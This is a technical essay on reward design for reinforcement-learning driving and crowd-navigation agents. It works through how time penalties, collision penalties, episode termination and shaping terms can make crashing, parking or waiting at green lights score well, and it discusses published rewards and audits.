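The crowd-navigation robot's penalty of 2 points per step has a similar side effect. A robot that makes no progress loses 200 points in 100 steps, as many as it loses for a collision. If a collision ends the trip, a robot with no prospect of reaching its goal loses fewer points by hitting something right away than by searching for more than 100 steps.

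The closest thing to an observed case comes from Hao's robot arm. In preliminary runs, each step carried a penalty and a collision ended the episode, and the collision rate rose to 100%. Hao then let episodes continue after a collision. The rise in collisions fits the calculation, but Hao does not describe the crashes as deliberate, and the arm would also have collided if it had failed to learn to avoid the pillars.

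### Accounting for failed trips

The designer can remove the gain from crashing early by penalizing a failed trip for the time it leaves unused. Suppose the ten-block trip has a limit of 40 steps, and a car that crashes loses 1 for each step remaining. Every crash then has a return of −40, whether it comes at step 1 or step 39. With a discount factor of 0.99 and no time limit, the equivalent penalty at the moment of the crash is 99, the discounted sum of losing 1 on every later step forever. The time penalty then ranks policies the same way as an arrival reward, as it did when only arrival could end the episode.

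A car that stalls until the limit also returns −40, so a car that can't reach its goal has no reason to prefer stalling to crashing unless the designer adds a separate collision penalty. The charge also does little to stop the car from running the red light. Running it now returns −10.6 on average, compared with −16 for waiting, and the time limit would have to exceed 310 steps before waiting became the better choice.

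Basing the penalty for not finishing on the agent's own progress is risky. *Reward Function Design for Crowd Simulation via Reinforcement Learning* (2023) studies simulated pedestrians whose reward is based on the energy they use. Standing still until time runs out can use less energy than walking to the goal, so the paper adds a penalty for not finishing. It warns that if a pedestrian has barely advanced, a penalty based on its progress can become large enough to destabilize training. If the pedestrian has moved away from the goal, the penalty can become a bonus.

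Another approach is to restart the agent within the same episode and add a penalty for the reset, as Vasan and colleagues do after a time-out. If a crash in the ten-block trip sends the car back to the start with a penalty of 20, then crashing at step 1 and then completing the trip lawfully returns −1 − 20 − 16 = −37. Crashing no longer reduces the total penalty because the car still has to make the whole trip.

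The restart position matters, though. If a robot is 60 steps from its goal and a reset would put it 30 steps away on average, crashing gives a return of about −51, which is better than the −60 from driving on. Returning the robot to where it crashed, or to the start of the trip, removes this incentive to crash. The car also still does better by running the light than by waiting, unless the reset penalty exceeds 288.

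Even if a robot can continue after a crash, it can still learn that crashing stops the time penalties if its learning algorithm treats the crash as the end of the episode. *Do We Really Need Immediate Resets?* (2026) lets a robot collide several times and retry within one episode, which sped up early learning, most consistently when the number of allowed collisions was small. But according to *ReBound* (Honda, Kada and Hosogaya, 2026), this method's value estimates still stop at each collision, so it would have the same problem under a time penalty.

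Honda and colleagues studied the opposite case, in which the rewards are mostly positive. Their one-tenth-scale car was rewarded for speed and penalized for collisions in proportion to its speed. After each collision, a separate controller backed it away from the wall and driving resumed. If the algorithm treats the collision as the end of the trip, it counts all the reward the car would have earned afterwards as lost, which they call a "hidden collision penalty". Their method counts only the reward lost to the delay. With a discount factor of 0.99 and 20 steps per second, a two-second recovery reduces the value of later rewards by about 33%, and a one-second recovery by about 18%. The car learned to drive substantially faster with this method than with conventional ones, in simulation and on a real track.

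*Building reliable sim driving agents by scaling self-play* describes removing a car when it crashes, with no further penalty. This deters crashes only because the car loses its reward for reaching the goal. If there is a time penalty, ending the episode at a crash adds a hidden reward for crashing, because the car avoids the remaining time penalties.

A simpler precaution is to keep the total time penalty small. *Multi-agent navigation based on deep reinforcement learning and traditional pathfinding algorithm* (2020) limits it so that even the longest trip cannot cost more than the arrival reward. The agent gets 1 for arriving, −0.5 for a collision and −0.0001 per step, so an early crash is never better than a successful trip. The car in the ten-block trip would also wait at the light, because running it saves only about 0.0006 points and carries a 2% chance of losing 1.5. It would still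 run lights where the crash risk is below about 0.04%, and any discounting would give it another reason to hurry.

*Aeolus Ocean* (2023), a simulator for uncrewed ships, follows the same principle. The time penalties for a full-length episode add up to 1, while a collision brings a penalty of 3 at the end of the episode and 0.25 for each step it lasts. But this limit applies only to the time penalty, and most of the ship's reward comes from other per-step terms that could be negative for long periods.

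### Fines, early endings and rule layers

Different ways of enforcing a signal have very different effects under a time penalty. In the ten-block trip with −1 per step, waiting at the light always gives a return of −16. The table shows the car's return for running it.

| What happens when the car runs the light | Average return | When waiting is better |
|---|---|---|
| It pays a fine F | −9.92 − F | F is above 6.08 |
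| The trip ends | −6 | Only with an arrival reward above 10 |
| The car has to stand still until the time limit T | −T | T is above 16 |
| A rule outside the policy holds the car at the line | Cannot happen | Always |

The designer has to make the fine large enough to deter the car from running the longest red light it will meet. Some designers also reward correct stops. *An LLM-Explainable DRL Framework for Passenger-Directed Autonomous Driving* (2026) uses a strong penalty for a violation, a moderate reward for a correct stop, and a penalty of the same size as that reward for a needless stop. In the ten-block trip, a reward for stopping at the light would reduce the fine needed by the same amount. But if the car could earn the reward more than once at the same light, it might stop, creep forward and stop again.

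Ending the trip when the car runs a red light is a strong deterrent if the car still has a lot to earn, so designs that reward route completion can rely on it. With only a time penalty, ending the trip makes running the light more attractive because the car escapes the remaining penalties. If an arrival reward is added, the amount needed to deter the car grows with the length of the red light, and is 34 for a 30-step light.

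*Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (2026) uses an intermediate method, in which a car that runs a red light, collides or leaves the road stops where it is but remains in the simulation. If a time penalty kept running, the stopped car would accumulate it for the rest of the episode, so waiting would be better than running any light that still allowed the car to arrive before the time limit. Stopped cars also become obstacles for everyone else. *Building reliable sim driving agents by scaling self-play* lists stopping as the option closest to the effect of a real collision, but notes that learning to drive around stopped cars makes training harder.

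A rule layer is a separate program that checks each action the policy chooses and replaces any that break a rule. It could make the car brake at a red light regardless of the wait or the reward. Abouelazm and colleagues describe one such layer, Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, which covers safe distances and yielding, but they found no reinforcement learning system for driving that used it. A rule layer can't enforce a rule about something it can't detect. Hao makes this point about pillars that the robot arm cannot observe, and it also applies to a traffic light hidden behind a lorry.

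A policy trained behind such a layer may also learn nothing about the rule. *reward redesign* describes this problem in a simulator with its own collision avoidance switched on. An agent that always accelerated got about the same reward as one that drove well, because the simulator did the braking. A car trained this way would always need the layer. The time penalty would also still apply at the light, so the car would have a reason to cut through a petrol station to avoid the wait.

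Combining the layer with a fine could solve the first of these problems. If the layer holds the car at the line, trying to run the light saves no time, so even a small fine for each attempt makes stopping voluntarily the better choice, whether the light is long or short. The layer and the fine would still depend on the same definition of running a light. If the stop line covered only one lane, as it did for Sisask and colleagues, the car could avoid both by driving round the line.

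## Collision penalties and the car that will not move

The collision penalties that keep a car from running a red light, or from crashing early to escape a time penalty, can also keep it from driving at all. A parked car rarely crashes, so an agent that crashes on most trips early in training may get a higher return by never setting off.

### When parking beats driving

Suppose a car receives R for arriving, loses C in a crash and gets 0 if it stays parked. If it drives, it arrives with probability p and crashes otherwise. Without discounting, its average return from driving is

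pR − (1 − p)C = p(R + C) − C.

Driving beats parking only if this is above 0, which means

p > C / (R + C).

With an arrival reward of 100 and a collision penalty of 43, this threshold is just above 30%, so a car early in training that arrives on 30% of its trips does better by staying parked. A designer who wants the trained car to drive only if it can arrive on at least 98% of its trips needs a penalty of 4,900, so no fixed penalty suits both stages of training.

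| Share of trips on which the car arrives | Collision penalty above which parking is better (R = 100) |
|---|---|
| 10% | 11 |
| 30% | 43 |
| 50% | 100 |
| 90% | 900 |
| 98% | 4,900 |
| 99.9% | 99,900 |

A collision penalty of about 185 made the car in the ten-block trip wait at the red light. With that penalty, and ignoring discounting, an agent early in training would have to arrive on about 65% of its trips before driving had a higher expected reward than staying parked.

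Even a small penalty gives the car a reason to drive carefully, because p(R + C) − C rises with p whatever the size of C. The size matters when avoiding a crash conflicts with another goal, such as saving time at a light, or when the car can choose not to drive.

Designers can also discourage a car from standing still. *Efficient and Generalized end-to-end Autonomous Driving System with Latent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) uses a reward that subtracts 200 for a collision and, to keep the car moving, 0.1 at every step. The step penalty is weak, since a car would have to stand still for 2,000 steps to lose as much as it does in one collision. The speed reward is a much stronger incentive to move. At the target speed of 8 metres per second, a car driving straight earns 7.9 per step and makes up for a collision in 26 steps.

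### The audit by Knox and colleagues

Knox and colleagues checked whether published driving rewards rank drives as people would, in an audit first released in 2021 and published in a journal in 2023. They reviewed 19 papers, including every one on reinforcement learning for driving that they found at the leading robotics and machine learning venues, and arbitrarily chose ten for closer study.

Thirteen of the 19 papers clearly used reward shaping, two arguably did and four did not. The added terms rewarded habits such as keeping to the lane centre, overtaking, steering straight or staying in the same lane. These often go with good driving, but a penalty for changing lanes also discourages a car from moving away from an erratic driver. Eight of the 13 papers were among the ten that the team studied closely. None of the eight separated its shaping terms from the reward that defined the task,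 or discussed whether the shaping might change the best policy.

Next, they compared a car that drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination with a car that stays parked. Nearly everyone would prefer the parked car, but seven of the nine rewards the team could score gave the crash a higher return.

The reward from the paper that introduced the CARLA simulator shows how a crash can score higher than staying parked. It gives 1 point per metre of progress, subtracts 2 if the car is fully in the wrong lane, and subtracts only 0.00002 for maximum collision damage. On a one-kilometre route, the drive that ends in a crash scores 501 and the parked car scores 0. Arriving scores 1,003, so this doesn't mean that a trained car would crash on purpose. Arrival scores higher than both the crash and the parked car under all nine rewards. One of the seven rewards that score the crash above parking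 was for a racing video game, and Knox and colleagues say readers should not judge it by road safety standards.

For the two rewards that passed this test, they asked how much risk each would accept. They calculated an indifference point, which is the success rate p at which driving and parking have the same average return:

return from parking = p × return from arriving + (1 − p) × return from crashing.

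This is the standing-still threshold again, with the returns calculated from each paper's full reward. They converted p into kilometres driven per collision, counting each drive that ends in a crash as half a trip.

| Paper behind the reward | Crash halfway | Stay parked | Arrive | Indifference point | Kilometres per collision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Isele and colleagues (2018), on crossing junctions with blocked views | −10.1 | −1 | 0.8 | 0.83 | 0.11 |
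| *LeTS-Drive* (2019), on driving through crowds | −2,342 | −120 | −31 | 0.96 | 1.02 |

The audit lists the *LeTS-Drive* crash return as −516, which would give an indifference point of 0.82. But its formula gives −2,342, which matches the published indifference point of 0.96.

Under both rewards, even a car that crashes often scores higher by driving than by parking. Under the stricter one, from *LeTS-Drive*, this is true of a car that crashes about once per kilometre. Knox and colleagues compared this with human drivers, including a drunk 16- or 17-year-old, whose crash rate they estimated by multiplying the US rate of police-reported collisions for that age group by 37. None of the nine rewards required safer driving than the drunk teenager's, and the strictest would still favour driving over parking at about 2,000 times the teenager's crash rate per kilometre. Police reports leave out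 many minor scrapes that a simulator would count, but that is unlikely to explain such a large gap.

Requiring the drunk teenager's level of safety through the collision penalty alone would take a penalty about 2,000 times the arrival reward, assuming trips are one kilometre long and parking returns 0. A car would then earn more by driving than by parking only if it arrived on more than 99.95% of its trips.

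The *LeTS-Drive* figure also depends on the time limit. The reward gives nothing for arriving and subtracts 0.1 per step, so only the penalties for standing still make driving worthwhile. The audit assumes that a parked car incurs them for 120 seconds. If the limit were 240 seconds, the indifference point would fall to 0.91 and the car would need to drive only about 0.4 kilometres per collision. Programmers may choose the time limit to save computing time, but it also changes how much collision risk a car can take and still score better by driving than by parking.

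An indifference point does not predict how safely a trained car will drive. Cornelisse and colleagues' reward favours driving over parking at any success rate above 50%, but their agents succeeded far more often than that in tests. The indifference point matters more when a car can't drive well, for instance in thick fog, and should stay parked.

The audit sets out eight checks in all. Besides unsafe shaping, wrong rankings and excessive risk, a reward fails if agents can learn a loophole in it. Knox and colleagues treat the other four as warning signs:

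- The reward leaves out something important, such as the passengers' experience.
- It counts one outcome twice, as when penalties for collisions and for repair costs both cover damage to the car.
- The designers tuned it by trial and error.
- The paper does not fully describe the reward, discount factor, termination rules and step length.

Designing a reward by trial and error can be a problem because designers tend to tune it with one algorithm and fairly short training runs. The reward may then fail with a different algorithm or longer training.

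### Have later rewards changed?

Later reviews show more variety in safety terms but no clear break with the older practice. In their 2024 review, Abouelazm and colleagues still found hand-set collision penalties and rewards that treat a near miss the same as safe driving. They note that industry safety standards don't define safety in a form a reward could use. Delavari and colleagues list newer terms, such as penalties for a short time to collision. They also list a small bonus for each step without a collision, which a parked car would collect as long as nothing hit it.

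Both reviews classify reward terms by purpose, which doesn't show how a complete reward ranks crashing relative to staying parked. No later audit seems to have repeated that comparison on a similar scale. The threshold formula gives a rough check of some recent rewards, including the one in *Ethics-Aware Safe Reinforcement Learning for Rare-Event Risk Control in Interactive Urban Driving* (2025), which penalizes hitting a pedestrian or cyclist more heavily than hitting a vehicle.

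| Reward | Arrival | Collision | Driving beats parking above |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Beyond Self-Play and Scale*, simple version | 2 | −0.5 | 20% success |
| *Ethics-Aware Safe Reinforcement Learning*, vehicles | 25 | −10 | 29% success |
| *Ethics-Aware Safe Reinforcement Learning*, pedestrians and cyclists | 25 | −15 | 37.5% success |
| Cornelisse and colleagues | 1 | −1 | 50% success |
| *Beyond Self-Play and Scale*, complex version | 2 | −3 | 60% success |

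These figures leave out all other reward terms, and rewards for speed or progress would lower the thresholds further. Five calculations from three papers are a small sample, not a systematic review, but none of them suggests that current rewards require anything close to human safety.

### Waiting at green lights

A car can also stop because stopping earns reward. In *CaRL*, Jaeger, Dauner and colleagues (2025) describe such a case, which they found while developing a simpler reward based on route completion. They had retrained Roach, a well-known driving agent for CARLA, with its original reward, which includes a term for driving at a target speed. At a red light the target speed is zero, so a car standing there earns the full speed reward with no risk of causing a crash. CARLA's lights are often red for a long time and green only briefly, and some cars learned to remain stopped on green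 and wait for the next red.

A simplified calculation suggests why a beginner would do this. Suppose a car earns 1 per step for the correct speed, which is zero at a red light, and 0 for standing at a green light. The light is green for 50 steps and then red for 300. With a discount factor of 0.99, a car that waits there forever, from the start of the green phase, has a return of about 59, while a car that drives on without ever crashing has a return of 99. If a crash ends the trip, waiting has the higher return for any car with more than about a 0.7% chance of crashing at each step.

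This fits what Jaeger and colleagues report. They show an agent that, after about 2 million training samples, waits at a green light, and they say many training runs later got past this. The trained cars still tended to slow down as they approached a green light. One slowed from 4 to 3 metres per second before the light and sped up to 5 after it. Jaeger and colleagues presume that such cars were trying to catch the next red light.

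The same reward also led to a more general failure to drive. When the team raised the number of samples per training update from 256 to 1,024, the agent stayed still on many routes, where it earned good rewards for its position and heading. The designer could remove the incentive to wait at green lights by giving no reward for a correct speed of zero. Another option is to end the episode if the car stands still with no obstacle or red light ahead, as one of the ten papers that Knox and colleagues studied closely does.

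### The car that would not merge

The car in *Correlated Proxies* that stopped on a motorway ramp comes from an earlier study, *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt, 2022). By stopping, the car raised the average speed but made commutes longer.

When the reward is the average speed of all cars, a car can earn more by stopping on the ramp than by merging. If 20 cars travel at 30 metres per second while one car stands on the ramp, the average is 28.6 metres per second. If that car merges and everyone slows to 28, the average falls to 28.

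Pan and colleagues found that the size of the agent's neural network determined whether it exploited this. Smaller networks learned to merge and slowed the other traffic slightly. Larger ones stopped the car, and the average commute became much longer. A designer who had tested only the smaller networks would not have seen the problem.

The team also tried to detect such behaviour automatically by comparing each agent's actions with those of a small network that people had judged acceptable. For the average-speed reward, the best of three detectors scored 71% on a measure where guessing scores 50%, and the other two scored 53% and 55%. Correcting the reward seems more reliable here, because stopping forever would score very badly if the commute time included the stranded car.

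### Robots that freeze in crowds

Robots can also freeze without having any reward to exploit. Trautman and Krause (2010) called this the freezing robot problem in *Unfreezing the Robot*. A planner predicts where each pedestrian might go and looks for a path that avoids them all. If it predicts each person's movement separately and ignores how people make room for one another, their possible positions can cover every route through a dense crowd, so the planner finds no safe path and the robot stops. The planner needs to account for how people will respond to the robot, and lowering the collision penalty would not correct its predictions.

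Researchers now use the name more broadly. The survey *Motion Planning in Dynamic Environments* (2026) applies it to robots with learned policies when they stop or become too cautious because most nearby actions look risky. It describes methods that predict where a robot is likely to freeze and steer it away from there, as well as rewards that encourage safe but less cautious movement. In these robots, the cause may be the reward, a limited view of the crowd, or both.

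Recent studies measure freezing directly. *HiCrowd* (2026) reports the percentage of time steps in which the robot's velocity reaches zero, alongside its collision and timeout rates. *Don't Freeze, Don't Crash* (Zhang, Xu and Aggarwal, 2026) reports the share of steps in which the robot moves below a low speed threshold. Reporting collisions as well is important because a robot could avoid freezing by pushing through people.

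Zhang and colleagues trained a robot among 11 to 16 simulated pedestrians in a square arena 3 metres wide, then tested it with up to 21. The robot spent less than 1% of its time frozen at every density, and with 21 pedestrians it reached its goal without a collision in 86.4% of trips. ORCA, a rule-based method that computes collision-free velocities and was given every pedestrian's exact position and velocity, did so in 74.8% of trips and froze more often as the crowd grew. ORCA has no reward, so a badly chosen collision penalty cannot explain its freezing. Two older learned methods collided and froze more as the crowd grew, so freezing does not always come from excessive caution.

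Zhang and colleagues warn that large collision penalties can encourage freezing. They added a potential-based reward that depends on the distance to the goal and to nearby people, and reduced the weight on people when many were close. With 21 pedestrians, this raised collision-free success from 79.6% to 86.4%. Without the reduced weight, success was 80.4%. At the densities used in training, the added reward made little difference. These comparisons measure safe arrival rather than freezing, so they don't establish that the new reward kept the robot moving.

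### Raising the penalty as the car improves

Many designers keep collision penalties low because they fear that a heavy penalty will make a car in training stop moving. Knox and colleagues accept that this can happen, since the car may learn, correctly, that it doesn't yet drive well enough, and then never leave the parking space to improve. They say designers can instead start training with a better policy, or start with a low penalty and raise it to its true value as the car becomes more skilled. The low penalty is temporary, so it doesn't change which policies are best under the final reward.

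The threshold table gives a possible schedule for raising the penalty. With an arrival reward of 100, the designer could keep the penalty below 43 until the car arrives on more than 30% of its trips, below 100 until it passes 50%, and below 900 until it passes 90%. If the penalty rises too quickly, the car stops driving and no longer gathers the experience it needs to improve. If the car's arrival rate is still below the threshold when the penalty reaches its final value, parking is the right choice under that reward.

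A penalty schedule based on the average success rate can still fail at difficult junctions. Suppose a car arrives on 95% of trips but would get through one busy crossing safely only 60% of the time. With a penalty of 900, driving is worthwhile on average, but at that crossing the car does better by stopping for good. The designer would have to check the success rate at each kind of junction before raising the penalty.

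Knox and colleagues did not test their proposal. The closest evidence comes from Freitag and colleagues, whose mobile robot succeeded more often when training began with the task rewards and added terms such as smoothness later. That result supports the general order but does not show how fast a collision penalty should grow.

### Starting from a car that can already drive

Imitating human drivers gives the car some skill before it faces a large penalty. If imitation alone gets it to its destination on 90% of trips, the designer can start with any penalty below 900 instead of one below 43. But this skill doesn't help if even a car that drives well would earn more reward by parking.

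Jaeger and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Lu and colleagues that combined imitation with a reward that penalized only collisions and leaving the road. The reward included nothing for progress, so a car that stood still would have had the best possible return in traffic that reacts to it. The car learned to drive because it was also trained to imitate people. Some simulators also replay recorded traffic that doesn't brake for a stationary car, so standing still could lead to a collision.

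The starting speed can have a similar effect. Jaeger and colleagues tested a reward with separate terms for comfort, obeying the speed limit and keeping a safe time to collision. A stationary car can get the maximum score on all three. In nuPlan, a simulator based on recorded drives, each car started at the human driver's speed, and the agent did not get stuck standing still during training. In preliminary tests in CARLA, the same kind of reward made performance worse.

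### Penalizing risk before the crash

A graded risk term penalizes dangerous situations before a collision happens. The car can then learn from near misses, and the designer may not need such a high collision penalty. Abouelazm, Michel and colleagues (2025), in *Balancing Progress and Safety*, surround each nearby vehicle or obstacle with a penalty that grows as their car approaches. Along one direction, it has the form

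risk = [((d − c) / r)ᵏ + 1]⁻ᵐ,

where d is the distance between the centres of the two vehicles, c is the distance at which they would touch, and r is the clearance the designer wants. The exponents k and m control how quickly the penalty fades. The risk is 1 at the point of contact and approaches 0 further away. One version uses a fixed clearance, and another adjusts it to the vehicles' speeds and accelerations.

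At junctions without traffic lights, the new reward lowered collision rates by 21% on average compared with older rewards, and the cars made more progress along their routes. The 21% figure is for the whole reward, which also makes the collision penalty depend on speed and does not penalize running out of time, so that cars will not hurry when they need to wait for others. The team warns that giving progress the lowest weight risks producing a car that always stands still.

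A risk term can contribute to that problem. If an average trip costs K in risk penalties and a parked car pays none, driving beats parking only if

p > (C + K) / (R + C).

With an arrival reward of 100 and a collision penalty of 43, adding risk penalties of 20 per trip raises the chance of arrival needed for moving to beat standing still from 30% to 44%. A potential-based risk term, like the one used by Zhang and colleagues, largely avoids this increase because the robot loses reward as it approaches people and regains most of it as it moves away.

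Designers also need to choose the size of the term carefully. The 2024 driving system with the small penalty for standing still subtracts another 200 at every step in which the time to collision is too short, which is as large as its penalty for a collision.

In *Risk-Aware Reward Shaping of Reinforcement Learning Agents for Autonomous Driving*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2023) raised the penalty for risky positions, such as the edge of the track, from 1 to 200 in a simple racing game. They also raised the reward for reaching new track from 1 to 1.4, so one risky moment cancelled the reward for about 143 new pieces of track. They trained three algorithms with each version of the reward and tested each agent over 1,000 episodes.

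| Agent trained with the new reward | Times off the track | Times near the edge | What it did |
|---|---|---|---|
| DQN | 0 | 42 | Took no action at any step |
| DDPG | 769 | 3,156 | Drove much as before |
| PPO | 5 | 3,177 | Drove, and braked far more often |

The DQN agent had the best safety counts because it did nothing. The PPO agent had left the track 721 times before the change, and the same reward that made it much safer left the DQN agent useless. Wu and colleagues discovered the problem only when they counted the agents' actions. Reporting distance driven alongside the safety counts would have exposed it immediately.

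Designers can also multiply the reward for progress by a safety factor instead of subtracting a penalty. *Beyond Policy Support* (2026) uses factors for time to collision, speed and lane position, none of which falls below 0.1. These factors shrink the reward for progress when the car drives poorly, but they can't make it negative. The method scores 3.2 seconds of driving at a time and gives −5 for a collision or for leaving the road by more than half a metre.

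Multiplying the reward's factors reduces the incentive to park but doesn't remove it. If each of the 32 steps in a segment can earn up to 1, a clean segment returns about 27.5, and driving beats standing still if the car has more than a 15% chance of avoiding failure. If one factor drops to 0.1, the segment returns 2.75 and the required chance rises to 65%. The reward also includes separate penalties for near misses, which would raise the required chance further.

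### Penalties for blocking traffic

None of these measures directly accounts for the drivers stuck behind a stationary car. *Interaction-aware Decision Making with Adaptive Strategies under Merging Scenarios* (2019) was an early attempt to include other road users in the reward. It subtracts 5 from a car's reward when that car forces another to brake hard, and 1 from the cars' joint reward for each sudden stop within 50 metres of the merge point.

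These penalties discourage a car from forcing its way into traffic but would do little about one that never merges. Once the vehicles behind it have stopped, it can stay on the ramp without causing any more sudden braking. Only the reward for finishing, which is between 5 and 20, encourages it to move.

A penalty for the time that other drivers lose would discourage endless blocking, but it also applies to lawful stops. Suppose three other cars queue behind the car at the red light in the ten-block trip, and the car loses 1 point per step for itself and 1 for each of them. Waiting six steps now loses 24 points instead of 6, so the penalty needed to keep the car from running the light rises about fourfold. To avoid this, the program has to exempt delays caused by a red light or a blocked road, and resume the penalty for delaying others when the way is clear.

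## Paying for route completion and ending the trip on a violation

A collision penalty large enough to stop a car from running red lights can also stop a car that is still learning from driving at all. Jaeger and colleagues kept the collision penalty tiny for their driving agent, CaRL, and deterred serious violations by ending the trip. CaRL earns reward only for covering its route, so when the trip ends early it loses whatever it could still have earned.

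### The CaRL reward, term by term

At each step t, the car receives

rₜ = RCₜ × (p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × …) − T.

RCₜ is the percentage of the route that the car completes during that step. Each p is a soft penalty factor, which equals 1 while the car keeps a rule and falls towards 0 when it breaks the rule. T is a terminal penalty, subtracted only when a violation ends the trip. In CARLA, the terms work as follows:

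| What the car does | Effect |
|---|---|
| Collides, or enters a junction on red | Trip ends, T = 1 |
| Leaves the road, runs a stop sign, strays over 30 m from the route, or stays at or below 0.1 m/s for over 90 seconds | Trip ends, T = 0 |
| Drives on the pavement or in an oncoming lane | Factor of 0 |
| Drifts from the lane centre, outside junctions | Factor falls from 1 at the centre to 0 at the lane marking |
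| Speeds | Factor falls from 1 at the limit to 0 at 8 km/h over |
| Comes within one second of a forecast collision | Factor of 0.5 for the next 500 steps |
| Exceeds n of six comfort limits, such as those on braking and turning | Factor of 1 − n/12 for the next 500 steps |

In the ten-block trip, each block is worth 10 points. A car that waits at the red light earns 100 points before discounting. A car that runs it ends its trip at the junction with 50 − 1 = 49 points, whether or not it would have crashed. With a discount factor of 0.99, the returns are 92.0 for waiting and 47.6 for running the light. When progress was the only reward, running the light gave a slightly higher return. With this reward, no red light is long enough to make running it worthwhile, because a car that runs it earns nothing afterwards.

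A route contains 100 percentage points, and the car can collect each of them only once, so circling or going back and forth earns nothing. This finite total also makes the soft factors effective, even though none of them can turn a reward negative. If a car drives a stretch of road at half reward, it can't return to collect the other half. Speeding isn't worthwhile for the same reason: at a limit of 30 km/h, driving 1 km/h too fast covers the road about 3% faster but cuts the reward for it by 12.5%.

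Without discounting, the factors that last 500 steps could create a loophole. A car that had just braked too hard would earn more by parking until the penalty expired and then continuing at full reward. It would have time to do so, because CaRL trained in CARLA at ten steps per second, which makes the penalty last 50 seconds, and a car may stand still for 90 seconds before its trip ends. CaRL's discount factor of 0.99 closes this loophole, because a 500-step delay shrinks all later rewards by more than 99%.

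The same discount factor also gives the car an incentive not to wait. For example, a car driving at 10 metres per second on a one-kilometre route earns 0.1 per step. Its discounted future reward is about 9.9, roughly what it earns in ten seconds of driving before discounting. If the car could enter a gap in traffic now or wait five seconds for a safe one, waiting would reduce its discounted future reward to 6.0. Entering the gap now would have the higher average return unless the risk of a crash exceeded about 36%.

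The time-to-collision factor counters much of this. If the gap is tight enough to trigger it, the car's future reward falls to about 5.0 even if there is no crash, so waiting is better. But the factor relies on a one-second forecast in which everyone keeps a constant speed, so it could miss a danger such as an approaching car that accelerates.

### Two rewards at two mini-batch sizes

Jaeger and colleagues compared CaRL's reward with that of Roach, the agent that sometimes learned to wait at green lights. Roach's reward is much denser because it adds up terms for matching a target speed, position and heading, which hand-written rules compute at every step.

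For each reward, they trained five agents with PPO at each of two mini-batch sizes and tested each agent three times. A mini-batch is the set of recorded steps that the algorithm averages over in each network update. The table gives the driving score, a CARLA measure that multiplies route completion by a penalty for infractions and has a maximum of 100.

| Reward | Mini-batch of 256 | Mini-batch of 1,024 |
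|---|---|---|
| Roach (dense) | 34 ± 7 | 2 ± 2 |
| CaRL (simple) | 21 ± 11 | 38 ± 3 |

At the usual size of 256, the dense reward did 13 points better than the simple one, as expected if frequent guidance helps. At 1,024, the dense reward failed almost completely, while the simple reward improved. With each reward at its better setting, the simple one leads by only 4 points, less than the spread between Roach's training runs.

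The stronger argument for the simple reward is that it allows more training. Large mini-batches let many simulators collect data in parallel. CaRL's design scored 31 with 10 million samples and a mini-batch of 1,024, and 64 with 300 million samples and a mini-batch of 16,384. The larger run took a week on one server with eight graphics processors.

PDM-Lite, a rule-based planner, still did better, scoring 73. It receives privileged information that no sensor system provides, including which test scenario is coming and how the benchmark has configured it. PlanT, which learned by imitating PDM-Lite, scored 62.

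The reward accounts for only part of CaRL's 42-point lead over Roach, which scored 22 with its published training settings. CaRL also had 30 times as much data, a wider view of the road and better settings. The better settings alone raised Roach's score to about 34. The comparison in the table is fairer and shows a smaller advantage.

When trained on the dense reward with a larger mini-batch, the Roach agent stood still on many routes. Jaeger and colleagues suggest that this is a local optimum, where small changes to the policy make the return worse even though a very different policy would be much better. Averaging over more steps removes noise from the updates, and that noise may be what normally lets the agent escape. Jaeger and colleagues did not test this hypothesis separately.

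A second possible cause is the number of updates, since with 10 million samples in total, a mini-batch four times as large means a quarter as many updates. By the end of training, the stuck Roach agent had begun to accelerate but couldn't yet steer, so it might have recovered with more updates. Fewer updates can't be the whole explanation, though, because CaRL's agent also had fewer and improved.

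Additive rewards can work with large mini-batches. The simple reward that Cornelisse and colleagues used is also a sum, and it worked with PPO and mini-batches of 32,768, but it gives a stationary car nothing. The failure in Roach's case more likely came from reward that a car can collect while standing still, although the two studies used different simulators and tasks.

CaRL's reward also gives an agent early in training very little reason to stay parked. The training routes were one kilometre long, so a car that crashes after 10 metres earns 1 point for progress and loses 1 for the crash, which leaves it with the same total as a parked car. A car that gets any further before crashing scores higher than a parked one. This is why Jaeger and colleagues insist that T must be small.

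They also want the reward to specify what the car should do, not how. One of the soft factors goes against this a little by rewarding the car for staying near the lane centre. They found that without it, the car could drive but had no concept of lanes.

The car's inputs can also dictate how it drives. CaRL originally saw an image of its route that marked the exact lane a route planner had chosen, and it changed lanes where the planner did, even when the reward left it free to choose. Giving CaRL a wider view and showing the planned lane only inside junctions cut collisions with vehicles by about a third. These changes also caused more wrong turns, and average route completion fell from 94% to 63% until the team scaled up training.

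### The survival bonus on nuPlan

The nuPlan simulator required a change to the reward. Every nuPlan trip lasts 15 seconds, even if the car completes its route in ten. Once the car has completed its route, it can't earn any more reward for progress, so it loses almost nothing by crashing. Jaeger and colleagues found that their agents drove aggressively to make quick progress and put less emphasis on avoiding collisions.

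They therefore added a survival bonus, a constant reward for every step until the trip ends. With 150 steps per trip, the new reward is

r*ₜ = 0.4 × rₜ + 0.6 × 100/150.

The bonus is 0.4 per step, or 60 over a full trip, and the maximum total is still 100. An agent that crashes at any point now loses the rest of the bonus.

This also makes parking score higher than crashing halfway, whereas under the CARLA version parking scores 0 and the crash scores 49. A car that stands still for 15 seconds now collects 60, while one that crashes halfway through both the route and the time collects 20 + 30 − 0.4 = 49.6. Driving has a higher average return than parking only if the car succeeds on more than about 21% of trips, assuming that its failures are crashes halfway.

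With this reward, CaRL scored 91.3 out of 100 on a standard nuPlan test when other traffic followed its recorded paths and 90.6 when that traffic reacted to the car. Both scores were the highest among the learned planners in the comparison, but about 1.5 points below the best rule-based planner.

### Ranking every trip or only the best one

The CARLA version of the reward fails the crash-versus-parked test, as did seven of the nine rewards that Knox and colleagues could score. Jaeger and colleagues instead require that the best possible policy under the reward also be the best under the benchmark's metric. CaRL's reward meets this standard in the sense that a complete trip without infractions earns the maximum under both.

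A good argument for this standard is that training searches for the policy with the highest return, and if it finds that policy, the order of the worse ones makes no difference. Correcting the order would also discourage beginners from driving. T would have to exceed 50 for a parked car to score above one that crashes halfway, and be almost 100 for it to score above one that crashes just before the destination. With T at 100, a beginner that crashes a tenth of the way along gets −90 and would do better by never setting off. Crashes in a simulator injure nobody, so it is reasonable to let beginners crash and learn.

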